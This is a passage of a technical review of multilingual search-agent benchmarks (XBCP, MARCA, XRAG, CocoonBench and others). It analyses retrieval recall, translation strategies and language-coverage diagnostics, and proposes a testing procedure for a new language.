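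When given the evidence, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 93% in the four European languages, 82% in the African ones and 76% in the East Asian ones. Its overall reading loss of 9.42 points therefore averages almost no loss in some languages with a large loss in others.

In Chinese, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6 had almost the same evidence recall, about 27% and 28%, but Qwen3.6 answered 11 of the 70 questions and GPT-OSS-120B only 4. Qwen3.6 also did better when given all the evidence. A better retriever would probably have helped both models, but GPT-OSS-120B also has trouble reading the Chinese evidence, a problem Qwen3.6 mostly doesn't have.

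The African-language results suggest that agents can use evidence in these languages once they have it. Qwen3.6 scored 94% with Yoruba evidence supplied but 7% when it had to search. Lu and colleagues conclude that most of the penalty for low-resource languages arises during retrieval. Despite the 94% score, Qwen3.6 may read Yoruba less well than English. GPT-5.4 translated the supplied pages from English, and an agent may be able to match many clues through names, dates and numbers without following the sentences. Pages written by Yoruba speakers are few and could also be harder to read.

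### Translated names

For the translation, GPT-5.4 was instructed to translate everything, including proper nouns. Many names would stay the same or nearly so in languages with the Latin alphabet, but they mostly change script in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

The BM25 results fit this explanation, since BM25 finds pages that share words with the query. With BM25, DeepSeek's evidence recall was 25% in Yoruba and 19% in French, but 6% in Japanese, 3% in Chinese and under 1% in Korean. Yoruba probably did so well because its pages kept many of the original names.

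This may make XBCP harder in East Asian languages than the real web is. A Japanese page about a little-known American author may well give her name in Latin letters beside the Japanese spelling, and a dense retriever or an agent could use that. XBCP's instructions didn't ask for both spellings. Changing the script could also lower scores in the oracle condition, because the agent has to turn an unfamiliar name back into English. Japanese spelling doesn't distinguish "l" from "r", for instance, so the agent can't always be sure of the original. GPT-5.4, which marked the answers, had instructions to accept translations and transliterations, but it might still reject a wrongly reconstructed surname.

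### Distractors in English

Lu and colleagues describe translating only the evidence documents, and they mention English distractors in their citation analysis, so the other 95,000 or so documents almost certainly stayed in English. If a retriever ranks documents in the query's language higher, an English query will bring up English distractors ahead of Korean evidence, even when the Korean page is the better match.

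*What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that multilingual-E5 favours documents in the query's language almost as strongly as BM25 does. This may explain why GPT-OSS-120B's evidence recall in XBCP fell from 25% to 7% with multilingual-E5-large, slightly below the 8% it got with BM25, even though E5 is a multilingual dense retriever. With Arctic-Embed-L-2.0, another multilingual retriever, recall fell only from 44% to 24%.

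*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tested a simple correction on a mixed collection of Arabic and English documents. The retriever had to return the ten best passages in each language instead of the 20 best from the whole collection. Overall retrieval accuracy improved by around 3–5% with the dense retriever BGE-M3 and by about 20% with multilingual-E5. If a similar rule raised recall in XBCP by as much, part of the loss there would be due to competition from English pages, not to a failure to match meaning across languages.

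English distractors may be realistic, since the real web has English pages on most subjects. But a Korean page on the real web also competes with other Korean pages, and in the cross-lingual corpus it has few to compete with. The corpus has only 419 Korean documents, each of them evidence for some question. An agent that searched in Korean with a retriever biased towards Korean would be choosing from a tiny collection of useful pages. XBCP may therefore exaggerate both the failure of English queries and the benefit of translating them.

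The languages in a corpus can change which queries work best. In *When Does Mixing Help?*, Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026) blended the vectors of a query in two languages and found that this helped when the documents were all in other languages. Plain English queries worked best when the corpus included English documents.

### Page length and repeated runs

XBCP follows the BrowseComp-Plus protocol, including its limit of 512 tokens per search result. In English, this is enough to include the answer in at least one document for 86.5% of the questions. The share is probably lower in languages that need more tokens for the same text, but a document still counts toward recall when the answer is cut off. This could partly explain the lower accuracy at similar recall. The limit seems to lower accuracy even without translation, since GPT-4.1's accuracy on English evidence rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when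 Chen and colleagues gave it a tool for opening whole documents.

Length can also affect the oracle condition. Chen and colleagues found that even in English, the evidence for 50 questions was too long for the context window of Qwen3-32B, an older model. A tester should record how often this happens in each language before calling the result a reading failure.

Lu and colleagues ran each combination of agent, retriever and corpus once. With 830 questions, the main drops are far too large to be noise, but smaller differences are less reliable. For example, GPT-OSS-20B solved 23 of the 69 German questions with Qwen3-Embedding-4B and only 11 with the larger 8B version. The smaller retriever also had higher evidence recall in German, so the difference may be partly real, but a single run is weak evidence for choosing the smaller retriever.

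The same caution applies to Lu and colleagues' attempt to improve the queries by adding the agent's current reasoning to each one before passing it to the retriever. In the ferry-clerk example, a short query about a literary prize would then also include the facts that the winner once sold ferry tickets and wrote about a flood. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose by 3.3 points with English evidence and 2.7 points in the cross-lingual setting. The 2.7-point gain alone is within sampling error if one treats the runs as independent, although accuracy and recall improved in all three versions of the corpus. The method is worth trying because it didn't require extra searches.

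A leaderboard score can't replace an English control run, either. Tevatron lists two results for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort with the same retriever, 44.1% from August 2025 and 57.0% from December. The later agent made more than twice as many searches.

### A procedure for a new language

Chen and colleagues have published the BrowseComp-Plus questions, documents and ready-made indexes for BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so a tester can reuse most of the work. For Korean, the steps would be:

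1. **Choose about 300 questions** and use all of them in both languages.
2. **Translate the documents.** This means about 1,800 evidence documents, plus the distractors that come up most often in a trial English run. Keep the original spelling of foreign names wherever a real Korean page would give it.
3. **Check the answers.** Have a Korean speaker confirm that each answer is still in the translated evidence. This is quicker than rating whole translations and more useful here.
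4. **Run the agent without search or documents** to find out how many questions it can answer from memory. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer 26% this way, against 3% for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort.
5. **Run four conditions:** searching with English evidence, searching with Korean evidence, receiving all the English evidence, and receiving all the Korean evidence. Keep the question and instructions in English, and run each condition at least three times.
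6. **Log the searches.** Record the language of every query, the documents it returned, and whether the text that the agent saw included the answer.
7. **Look for crowding by English pages.** *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) describes an easy way to do this: take the top 20 results, remove the correct documents, and count the languages of the rest. If nearly all are English even though the corpus has plenty of Korean distractors, try taking equal numbers from each language. Test any reranker, a component that reorders the first results, separately, because *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that these also favour English and the query's language.
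8. **Sort the failures.** Take the questions that the agent usually solved by searching English evidence but not Korean evidence, and use the table below.

| Did the Korean searches return a document with the answer? | Was the agent right with all the Korean evidence supplied? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Finding: the queries, the retriever or competing English pages |
| No | No | Both finding and reading, or a damaged translation |
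| Yes | No | Reading, matching names, or a damaged translation |
| Yes | Yes | Using evidence during a search: the answer was cut off, other clues were missing, or the agent lost track |

If most failures are in the first row, the next step is to change the retriever or the queries and repeat only the search runs. If most are in the third, it makes sense to try another model on the supplied evidence first, since that test needs no searching and costs much less. For the last row, letting the agent open whole documents would show whether the failures disappear.

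## Translating the query or searching in the local language

When an agent fails to find evidence in another language, one remedy is to write its queries in that language. This is simplest when nearly all the evidence is in one language and the tester knows which one.

### Five ways to look up one local fact

Suppose a Brazilian living in Busan, South Korea, asks an agent in Portuguese what the Gangseo district office charges to take away an old mattress. The answer is in Korean, probably in a fee table on the district's website.

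The agent could search in Portuguese, the user's language. The place names would stay the same, but the other words would match pages about Brazil. People in São Paulo call the city's bulky-waste collection *cata-bagulho*, so the most natural search term would bring up São Paulo's rules. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) describes a similar effect in a generative search interface, where the language of a shopping question influences which market the recommendations come from. The interface gave no citations, so the cause could be either the search step or the model.

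Another option is to translate the question into English. An English search would probably find guides for foreign residents, which may quote an old fee or describe the district of the same name in Seoul. Older pages may spell Gangseo and Busan as Kangso and Pusan. Translation also loses the official name of the charge, since "bulky waste fee" and "large-item disposal charge" are both reasonable translations and a page may use neither.

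The agent could instead translate each query into Korean. Koreans would understand a literal translation of "mattress collection price", *maeteuriseu sugeo gagyeok* (매트리스 수거 가격), but searching for it may favour private removal firms. The official term is *daehyeong pyegimul susuryo* (대형폐기물 수수료), or "large waste fee", and residents also speak of buying a "sticker". An agent that opens one good page will see these words and can use them in its next query.

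The owner of a document collection can translate all of it in advance so that Portuguese or English queries match, but on the live web an agent can only translate pages after finding them. Either way, the translation may mistranslate names. For example, a careless translator could replace the name Gangseo with its literal meaning, "west of the river".

Finally, the agent could search in both Korean and English and merge the results, most simply by taking them from each list in turn. The district's Korean page would give the fee, and an English guide might explain how to buy the sticker. If the two give different fees, the agent should trust the district's page.

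### MARCA: the same questions in English and Portuguese

*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) contains 52 questions in nine subject areas, each in English and Portuguese. Only the language of the question and its marking checklist changes between versions, and the agent decides how to search.

Each question covers several people or things and needs a complete answer. For example, a question requesting a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes has a 14-item checklist, with items such as naming *The Brutalist* as best drama. GPT-4.1 marks whether the answer satisfies each item, and the score is the share satisfied. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, the checklist uses the value on the web at marking time.

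In the basic set-up, one agent gets Google results through a service called Serper, opens pages with a second tool, and can make up to 40 rounds of tool calls. In the other, a main agent without web access can hand parts of the question to subagents that search the web. Each model answered every question three times in each language and set-up. The table shows average scores in percent, with the change from English to Portuguese in brackets.

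| Model | One agent, English → Portuguese | With subagents, English → Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.5 → 89.6 (+1.1) | 89.7 → 88.9 (−0.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7 → 85.5 (+1.8) | 88.1 → 87.2 (−0.9) |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 → 85.2 (+1.5) | 82.7 → 81.9 (−0.8) |
| Gemini-3-flash | 82.8 → 73.3 (−9.5) | 83.1 → 82.0 (−1.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 82.6 (+1.1) | 77.9 → 82.5 (+4.6) |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.9 → 79.7 (+2.8) | 83.0 → 77.3 (−5.7) |
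| Sabiá-4 | 74.3 → 69.5 (−4.8) | 83.2 → 80.0 (−3.2) |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 70.9 → 70.5 (−0.4) | 72.1 → 75.3 (+3.2) |
| Qwen-3-235B | 66.8 → 67.7 (+0.9) | 75.3 → 67.8 (−7.5) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.8 → 58.5 (−7.3) | 70.1 → 59.8 (−10.3) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.0 → 63.1 (−0.9) | 71.9 → 73.5 (+1.6) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.8 → 47.5 (−5.3) | 54.0 → 51.7 (−2.3) |
| Qwen-3-30B | 46.9 → 48.4 (+1.5) | 52.0 → 49.3 (−2.7) |
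| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 26.0 → 29.9 (+3.9) | 31.7 → 35.4 (+3.7) |

On average, scores were lower in Portuguese than in English, by 1.0 point with one agent and 1.6 points with subagents. Using subagents made a bigger difference than the language did, raising the average score by 3.6 points in English and 3.0 in Portuguese. Even Sabiá-4, a model from Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company that led the work on MARCA, did worse in Portuguese than in English.

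Most of the differences between languages are too small to interpret. The published error bars show how much scores vary when a model repeats the same 52 questions, but not how much they would change with different questions. If the difference between languages on a single question had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin over 52 questions would be about ±7 points. Only four of the 28 differences in the table exceed that margin. Two of the four are for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so it is probably weaker on questions in Portuguese. Gemini-3-flash's 9.5-point loss almost disappeared with subagents, which suggests that the loss didn't come from a general weakness in Portuguese.

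The small average difference doesn't show that agents search the Portuguese web well. Almeida and colleagues suggest that some models translate their queries into English, and that this fails for subjects such as Brazilian government posts or the Copa Libertadores, the South American football tournament, but they report neither the query languages nor separate scores for such questions. An easy check would be to sort the 52 questions by where their evidence is and compare scores between languages within each group.

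### Translation compared with multilingual retrieval

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (Zuo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares the options more directly, though without agents, on two collections. One has European newspaper articles and nine pairs of query and document languages, such as English–German and Finnish–Russian. The other has English queries and passages in Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba from African news sites and blogs.

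The table shows average ranking scores from 0 to 1, which are higher when relevant documents come near the top. The two columns use different measures, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Method | European languages | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the query, then use BM25 | 0.297 | 0.146 |
| Translate the documents, then use BM25 | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| No translation, NV-Embed-v2 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
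| No translation, BGE-M3 | 0.272 | 0.392 |
| No translation, multilingual-E5 | 0.181 | 0.327 |

In the African languages, translating the query gave by far the worst result, while BGE-M3 did well without translation. The results were much closer in the European languages, where NV-Embed-v2 was slightly ahead of query translation with BM25, which beat the other four dense retrievers. A tester therefore can't use results in German to choose a retriever for Swahili.

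The European averages for the two kinds of translation also leave out a difference between document languages. Translating the documents worked better for all three language pairs with German or Finnish documents. Translating the query worked better for all three with Italian documents and two of the three with Russian ones. German and Finnish join words into long compounds, so a search for the German word *Gebühr* (fee) can miss *Entsorgungsgebühr* (disposal fee). Translating the documents often splits these compounds, which may explain part of the difference.

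Query translation lets a search system switch to a better translator without translating the whole collection again. But *Simple Yet Effective Neural Ranking and Reranking Baselines for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2023) points out that queries are harder to translate than documents, since they often aren't full sentences. The method also needs a good retriever in the document language. Zuo and colleagues tried translated queries only with BM25, so their results don't show how well translated queries work with a strong dense retriever.

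Translation matters less when the retriever already handles both languages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* found that translating the documents had only small, inconsistent effects on dense retrieval. Translation can also matter less when a strong language model reorders the results. On the African collection, with BGE-M3 as the retriever, GPT-4.1 raised the score from 0.392 to 0.493 when reordering the original documents and to 0.511 when reordering translated ones. RankZephyr, a weaker reranker, lowered the score to 0.365 with the original documents but raised it to 0.477 with translations.

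All of these tests allow only one query per question. An agent that gets poor results from a bad translation can reword it, so query translation may do less harm in an agent than you would expect from the 0.146. But an agent can also compound an error by following a wrong result for several more steps. The retriever scores are useful for choosing a retriever for a private collection, but they don't predict an agent's accuracy on the live web.

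### Translating the pages after finding them

*XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) tests models on news articles supplied to them, with no searching. In one part of the test, each question comes with four articles in English and four in the user's language (German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic). Each group of four has one useful article and three distractors, and the model needs both useful articles to answer.

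GPT-4o answered 57.6% of questions correctly on average. Switching the question to English added 0.7 points, then switching the useful articles added another 2.9, and switching the distractors added 0.4. Most of this small gain came from translating the useful articles. With everything in English, the other four models gained about 4 to 8 points. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may read other languages well enough to gain less.

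The other part of XRAG shows a risk of relying on English pages. All the articles are in English, and only the language of the question varies. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% with English questions to an average of 55.5% in the four other languages. Some models often replied in English instead of the user's language, which XRAG counts as wrong. A developer who has an agent search in English should check that it still answers in the user's language.

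### Adding English to a native search

Liu, Trenous and colleagues report that in an initial study of real requests from users in Germany, Japan and Spain, combining English and native-language search results worked better than using either alone. This is the most realistic evidence for merging, but the data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the result. The study also covers all kinds of requests, not just those with evidence mainly in one language.

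The agent in *CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) searches in a fixed order. Its first search covers Wikipedia in the question's language, its second covers all four languages in the test, and any later search covers only English. A translation model translates the results into the question's language. The agent then compares the new facts with what it found in the first search.

Two small Qwen2.5 models were trained as search agents and tested on questions in English, French, Thai and Arabic. The 3-billion-parameter agent gave the reference answer 40.9% of the time, compared with 36.8% for a multilingual version of Search-R1. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 45.9% and 42.8%. Removing the translation and comparison of facts lowered the smaller agent's score by 2.4 points. Removing a training reward that gives partial credit for similar spellings lowered it by 12 points,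 so strict string matching in the reward may lower scores more than poor handling of foreign pages does.

CroSearch-R1 can search several times, which makes it closer to a web agent than a single-step test. But none of its experiments changed only the search order, so they give no direct evidence that starting in the question's language helped. Removing the English Wikipedia hurt performance in every other language, while removing any other Wikipedia hardly affected performance on English questions. This probably depends on the questions, which come from MKQA and were translated from questions people originally asked in English, so the English Wikipedia is likely to cover them. Removing the English pages would probably matter much less for the mattress question.

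Searching in a second language also uses up part of the search budget. Suppose a Korean query finds the fee half the time. When it fails, an English query succeeds 20% of the time and a reworded Korean query succeeds 30% of the time. Adding the English query raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, but rewording the Korean one raises it to 65%. The agent should switch languages only when a query in the other language is more likely to succeed than another attempt in the same one. For a local fact, that is probably only after a few good queries in the local language have failed.

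### Mixed-language queries

An agent can mix both languages in one query instead of running two searches, for example by keeping "Gangseo-gu" in Latin letters and writing the rest in Korean. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mixing by rewriting English queries to include some Chinese or Japanese words, but kept all the documents in English.

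On a collection of arguments about public questions, BM25's ranking score fell from 60.3 to 37.7 out of 100 with English–Chinese queries, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's fell from 75.8 to 68.6. On a collection of biomedical papers, their scores fell by 9.2 and 5.0 points respectively. Scores generally fell less for multilingual retrievers than for English-centred ones, but even the largest models scored lower. The drops were much smaller on queries for program code, and BM25's score even rose.

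Despite these results, mixing languages may sometimes help an agent. Every Chinese word in the rewritten queries replaced an English word that could have matched an English page. If the evidence is in Korean, replacing English words with Korean ones should help, and a foreign brand or surname in Latin letters may match the page exactly. This was another single-step test, and it provides little evidence about adding a native name to an otherwise English query. Commercial search engines accept only text, so an agent can't send them the blended query vectors that Zhu and colleagues studied.

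### Taking names from the pages

An agent has an advantage over single-step retrieval because it can learn the right search terms from its first results. *MARS* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its agent searches for exact strings in Wikipedia collections in several languages and chooses which language to search at each step. When a passage seems to introduce the person or thing in the query, a program copies the names and aliases it gives for the agent to reuse. If a search finds nothing, the program looks for the same words in the English collection and takes the names from there.

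| Source of the search terms | Searches with no results | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own translation | 32.2% | 37.1% |
| An external translation | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Names found in the collection | 24.3% | 40.3% |

Using names from the collection instead of the agent's own translations cut the share of empty searches by about a quarter. Exact string matching probably exaggerates the benefit, since Google can often match a different spelling. The full method also rewards the agent during training for reusing these names, so prompting alone may help less.

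A developer could instruct the agent to follow the same routine on the live web. The agent would look for the Korean name on an encyclopedia page or in the search results, copy it exactly, and use it in the next query. This should also work for official terms such as *daehyeong pyegimul*, although MARS tested only names.

### Which language agents choose

There is little published evidence on which languages agents search in when their instructions don't specify one. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, describes an agent that often searched only in English on tasks that involved other languages. It searched for the Chinese poet "Dai Wangshu" under that spelling and never tried 戴望舒, so it missed pages from the region. The same agent searched for "walks" in baseball statistics and missed pages that use "base on balls". Its failure to try Chinese characters may therefore be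 part of a more general failure to vary search terms.

Newer agents seem to switch languages. Zeng, Liu and colleagues used software to identify the language of every query in CocoonBench, and found that staying in the prompt language or English explained only 5.8% of the errors they could classify. But CocoonBench's questions require evidence in several languages, which pushes agents to switch, so the same models may switch less often when given an ordinary Korean question.

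A direct test of an instruction to search natively is still missing. K-BrowseComp would suit it well, because its evidence is on the Korean web. A tester could run the same agent on the 300 questions with three versions of its standing prompt:

- no instruction about language
- search only in English
- search in Korean first, reuse names and official terms from the results, and try English after three failed searches

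The rest of the prompt should stay the same and in English, since translated prompts lowered accuracy in Lu and colleagues' XBCP tests. The tester should log each query and check a sample by hand, because software can easily misjudge the language of a query that is mostly names. If the runs disagree about as often as in the earlier 300-question example, the test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points.

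The log would also show whether the agent followed the instruction. If the agent wrote Korean queries and its score didn't rise, the next step is to check whether the search tool returns any Korean pages, which depends partly on the tool's language and country settings.

### Choosing an option

When an agent searches the live web and the relevant pages are in one known language, a sensible starting point is to write queries in that language, take names and official terms from the results, and keep English as a fallback. The evidence for this approach is indirect, so a tester should compare it with the agent's default behaviour before adopting it.

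| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user's language | The evidence is in that language, or a private collection has a retriever that works well in both languages | Results about the user's country instead of the place in question |
| Translate the question into English | The subject is international, or the agent writes poor queries in the evidence language | Missing local pages, outdated guides and a final answer in the wrong language |
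| Translate each query into the evidence language | The fact is local, the search engine covers the language well, and the agent can reword its queries | Literal translations that miss official names and everyday terms |
| Translate the documents | The collection is private and fairly stable, and the retriever or the model is weak in its language | The cost of translation, and damaged names |
| Search in two languages and merge | Each language has facts that the other lacks, and the search budget is large | Wasted searches and conflicting facts |

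## Questions whose evidence is spread over several languages

The evidence for the mattress question was all in Korean, and the place names made that clear. Other questions need facts from pages in two or more languages, without naming the languages. The agent then has to work out where to look, keep track of the languages it has tried, and combine what it finds.

CocoonBench, by Zeng and colleagues, is the main test of agents on questions whose evidence is spread over several languages. It is named after what they call a language information cocoon, in which an agent keeps searching in languages that lack the evidence it needs. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) had already used a similar phrase in *Faux Polyglot* for the way language limits people's access to information. XBCP's multilingual corpus also spreads a question's evidence over several languages, but Lu and colleagues did this by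 translating English documents at random. Zeng and colleagues instead looked for people and things that have names in some languages but not in others.

### How CocoonBench builds a question

The questions come from a frozen copy of Wikidata, which stores each person, place or thing as a numbered entry with names in various languages and links to other entries. A program picks a target and collects clues about it from these links. Zeng and colleagues explain the method with a simplified question:

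- A town has a church named after the Archangel Gabriel.
- A hieromonk (a monk who is also a priest) was born in a village in the same town's territory.
- Which country is the town in?

The town is Čelinac, so the answer is Bosnia and Herzegovina. The hieromonk is Iguman Antonije, who was born in the village of Grabovac.

The program first checks that the clues lead to only one target. If $C_i$ is the set of Wikidata entries that fit clue $i$, only the target $x^*$ may fit all $N$ clues:

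$$\bigcap_{i=1}^{N} C_i = \{x^*\}$$

Next, it removes each clue in turn and checks that the answer becomes ambiguous:

$$\left|F\Big(\bigcap_{j \neq i} C_j\Big)\right| > 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $F$ maps targets to answers, in this example towns to countries. If every town with a suitable church were in Bosnia, the hieromonk clue would be unnecessary and the question would fail.

The last check concerns names. Let $R$ be the set of hidden entities that the agent has to find on the way to the answer, and let $\Lambda(v)$ be the languages in which entity $v$ has a usable name. The minimum language cover is the smallest set of languages $L$ that includes at least one name for every hidden entity, and its size is

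$$\tau(R) = \min_{L}\,\{\,|L| : L \cap \Lambda(v) \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } v \in R\,\}$$

In the example, the church has a usable name only in French and Antonije has one only in Serbian, so the cover is French plus Serbian and $\tau(R) = 2$. If the church also had a Serbian name, Serbian alone would be enough, and the program would reject the question because it keeps only those that need at least two languages. The entities that create this need must also have no usable English or Chinese name.

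A question that passes these checks is then reworded to hide the key names. To catch shortcuts, the researchers search Google for the whole question and for each clue separately, using a fixed set of queries in English, Chinese and each language of the cover. They drop the question if queries in a single language bring up the answer in a title, snippet or web address.

The final test has 200 questions, and 85% of them have two clues. Four in five questions need two languages. These cover 94 language pairs, most often Lithuanian–Russian. A few questions need nine or more languages.

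### Ten models in three prompt languages

Each question exists in English, Chinese and a designated language, one that has a name for something in one of the clues. For the Čelinac question, this could be French. There are 33 designated languages, most of them European.

Ten models answered all three versions with the same tools, including Google through Serper. They could take up to 1,000 turns and six hours per question, a far looser limit than K-BrowseComp's ten searches. Average accuracy over the three versions ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 95% margins of about 6 points either way.

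Neither English nor Chinese was the better prompt language for all models. Scores for individual designated languages are mostly too uncertain to use. The models averaged 20% on questions in Korean and 85% on those in Japanese, but Korean and Japanese had only two questions each.

### Where the wrong runs first went off the route

Zeng and colleagues compared the log of every wrong run with the route the program had recorded for the question. They counted a language as searched if the agent wrote a query or opened a page in it. They then labelled each wrong run with the first stage it failed to complete.

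| First stage not completed | Share of classifiable errors |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the prompt language, or got no further than English | 5.8% |
| Tried other languages, but no needed one apart from the prompt language | 22.2% |
| Tried some of the needed languages, but not all | 37.8% |
| Tried all the needed languages, but found nothing on the recorded route | 9.6% |
| Found part of the route, but not the key entity for every clue | 19.3% |
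| Found every key entity, but not the answer's Wikipedia page or Wikidata number | 3.5% |
| Found that page or number and still failed | 1.9% |

The first three rows add up to 65.7% after rounding, so about two thirds of the wrong runs ended without covering the needed languages. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 made 439 queries in English for a question about a gallery whose coverage was in Persian, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Such cases are rare, and most agents did switch languages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is choosing the right languages and covering all of them.

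The 5.8% may be somewhat too low. The software that identified query languages is right about 96.5% of the time on its own test, so in a run of 100 queries it could easily mistake a few Czech ones for Slovak. A single mistake could make an agent that searched only in Czech appear to have switched languages.

The models also tended to make errors at different stages. Claude Opus 4.8 made 80.7% of its errors before covering the needed languages, while Kimi-K3 made 54.7% of its errors after covering them but before recovering the evidence. These percentages are shares of each model's own errors, not comparisons of how many errors the models made. Claude had a higher share of early errors than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only about half as many, because it made far fewer errors overall.

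### Most of the right runs missed languages too

If missing languages caused most of the wrong answers, right runs should have covered the languages more often than wrong runs. Zeng and colleagues applied the same labels to right runs. They don't report the share of right runs that never covered all the languages, but we can calculate it from their other figures.

1. They report that 899 wrong runs are 37.76% of the classifiable errors, so there were about 2,381 wrong runs.
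2. Runs that covered the languages but didn't recover all the evidence make up 32.3% of the errors, or about 770. Runs of this kind fail 54.4% of the time, so there were about 1,415 of them, and 645 were right.
3. Those 645 are 20.5% of the right runs, so there were about 3,150 right runs in total.
4. Runs that found strong evidence for the answer make up 1.9% of the errors, or about 46. Runs of this kind are right 83.1% of the time, so about 226 were right, or 7.2% of all right runs.

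The remaining right runs never completed the cover:

$$100\% - 20.5\% - 7.2\% \approx 72\%$$

About seven in ten of the runs that answered correctly therefore did so without searching in all the supposedly necessary languages. The same method gives approximate counts for every stage. As a check on the arithmetic, these counts reproduce the published failure rate of 39.2% for the runs outside the group in step 2.

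| How far the run got | Wrong runs | Right runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never covered all the languages | 1,565 | 2,277 | 59% |
| Covered them, but found nothing on the route | 229 | 103 | 31% |
| Found part of the route | 460 | 467 | 50% |
| Found every key entity | 83 | 75 | 48% |
| Also found strong evidence for the answer | 46 | 226 | 83% |

Runs that never covered the languages were right 59% of the time. Runs that did cover them were right 52% of the time.

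This seriously weakens the diagnosis that most failures come from poor language choices. If 66% of the students who failed an exam hadn't read the last chapter, but 72% of those who passed hadn't either, skipping the chapter wouldn't explain the failures. Similarly, the 65.7% figure accurately describes where the wrong runs had searched, but it doesn't explain why they were wrong.

The evidence also doesn't show that covering more languages does harm, because a hard question keeps an agent searching for longer, and a longer search is likely to include more languages. Comparing runs on the same question would remove much of this problem. Zeng and colleagues made such a comparison for the later stages but did not publish one for language coverage.

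Within the same question and prompt language, the odds of a right answer were 1.8 times as high for runs that found something on the recorded route, and a further 2.1 times as high for runs that went on to find every key entity. For strong evidence the ratio was 2.7, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.7 to 12.6. These are still correlations, because an agent that already suspects the right answer will look it up to check, which brings up the pages that the audit counts as progress.

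### Why an agent can succeed without the cover

The cover depends on which names Wikidata contains, and the web contains many more. For example, in *ČELINAC*, an English travel guide to the town, Bills calls the church in Čelinac the Church of the Archangel Gabriel, describes its two towers and dome, and gives its local name in Latin letters. Tourism BiH's *The Orthodox Church of Holy Archangels Gabriel* is another English page about it. These pages don't mention Antonije and might not rank high in a search, but an agent could find the church through them without using French.

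Wikidata may also have a usable name even when the English field is empty. Editors can enter a default name that applies to every language without one of its own, according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikidata's developers track their work. The developers plan to use default names to reduce the number of identical names stored separately for each language. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they treated default names. If they ignored them, the program could have wrongly recorded some entities as having no English name.

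The agent may also not need every clue to answer correctly. The check for necessary clues ensures that one clue alone leaves several possible answers in Wikidata, but an agent can still guess the right one. Guessing is easiest when the answer is a country, since a word like "hieromonk" already points to the Orthodox world. Models may also have memorized some answers, and the paper reports no scores for models without search tools.

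Some correct runs probably used the needed languages in ways the audit didn't detect. The audit doesn't count search results as evidence that an agent used a language, so an agent could type Antonije's name in Latin letters, read a Serbian snippet, and get no credit for Serbian. The audit also identifies an opened page's language from its address, so it would probably miss the language of many pages outside Wikipedia.

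The shortcut check can't rule out these possibilities because it uses a fixed set of queries and covers only the results page, while an agent can reword a query dozens of times and read whole pages.

Zeng and colleagues give one detailed example of a question that needs two languages. The task is to find the present name of a settlement that became the administrative centre of a Soviet labour camp. The clues describe two prisoners, a former judicial official and a veterinarian who had been a municipal head, and explain that the camp's administration moved along a railway from a mining settlement. In the example, Chinese and English queries bring up other camps, and a first Russian query also fails. A Latvian query then finds the veterinarian, Teodors Ermansons, and the name of the camp, Vyatlag. A second Russian query using that name leads to the answer, Lesnoy.

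However, the Latvian query already includes Ermansons's name and the Latvian name of the camp, which aren't in the question. An agent would have to find them first, so the demonstration doesn't show that the Latvian step is possible from the question alone. It doesn't show that the step is necessary either, because an agent could search in Russian for the history of one camp after another until it found a matching railway. The question is hard, though, since only 9 of the 30 runs got it right.

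The questions may also have more than one correct answer. Wikidata records only some of the world's churches and hieromonks, so other towns may well fit the simplified Čelinac question. An agent that finds another suitable town in Serbia would be marked wrong. Many draft questions for BrowseComp-ZH also lacked a unique answer.

Two extra runs would test the cover properly. In one, the agent would have no search tools, which would show how many answers it remembers or guesses. In the other, the search tool would accept only English queries and return only English pages. If an agent that normally scores 65% still scored 55% with English-only search, most of the questions it can solve wouldn't need the cover. With 200 questions and about as much disagreement between runs as in the earlier examples, the comparison would probably detect a drop of 10 points.

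### Changing the prompt language

The three versions of each question provide better evidence than the stage labels, because the researchers, not the agent, chose the prompt language. They compared the designated-language run with the English and Chinese runs of the same model on the same question. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals for accuracy.

| Outcome in the designated language | Compared with Chinese | Compared with English |
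|---|---|---|
| Covered all the needed languages | +18.4 | +15.3 |
| Tried no needed language apart from the prompt language | +12.3 | +13.0 |
| Tried some needed languages, but not all | −35.8 | −35.0 |
| Gave the right answer | −1.7 (−4.3 to 1.0) | +0.7 (−1.9 to 3.3) |

The search path changed a lot, but accuracy hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues interpret the second row as a side effect of the designated language, which gives the agent a place to start but also draws it towards plausible but wrong languages.

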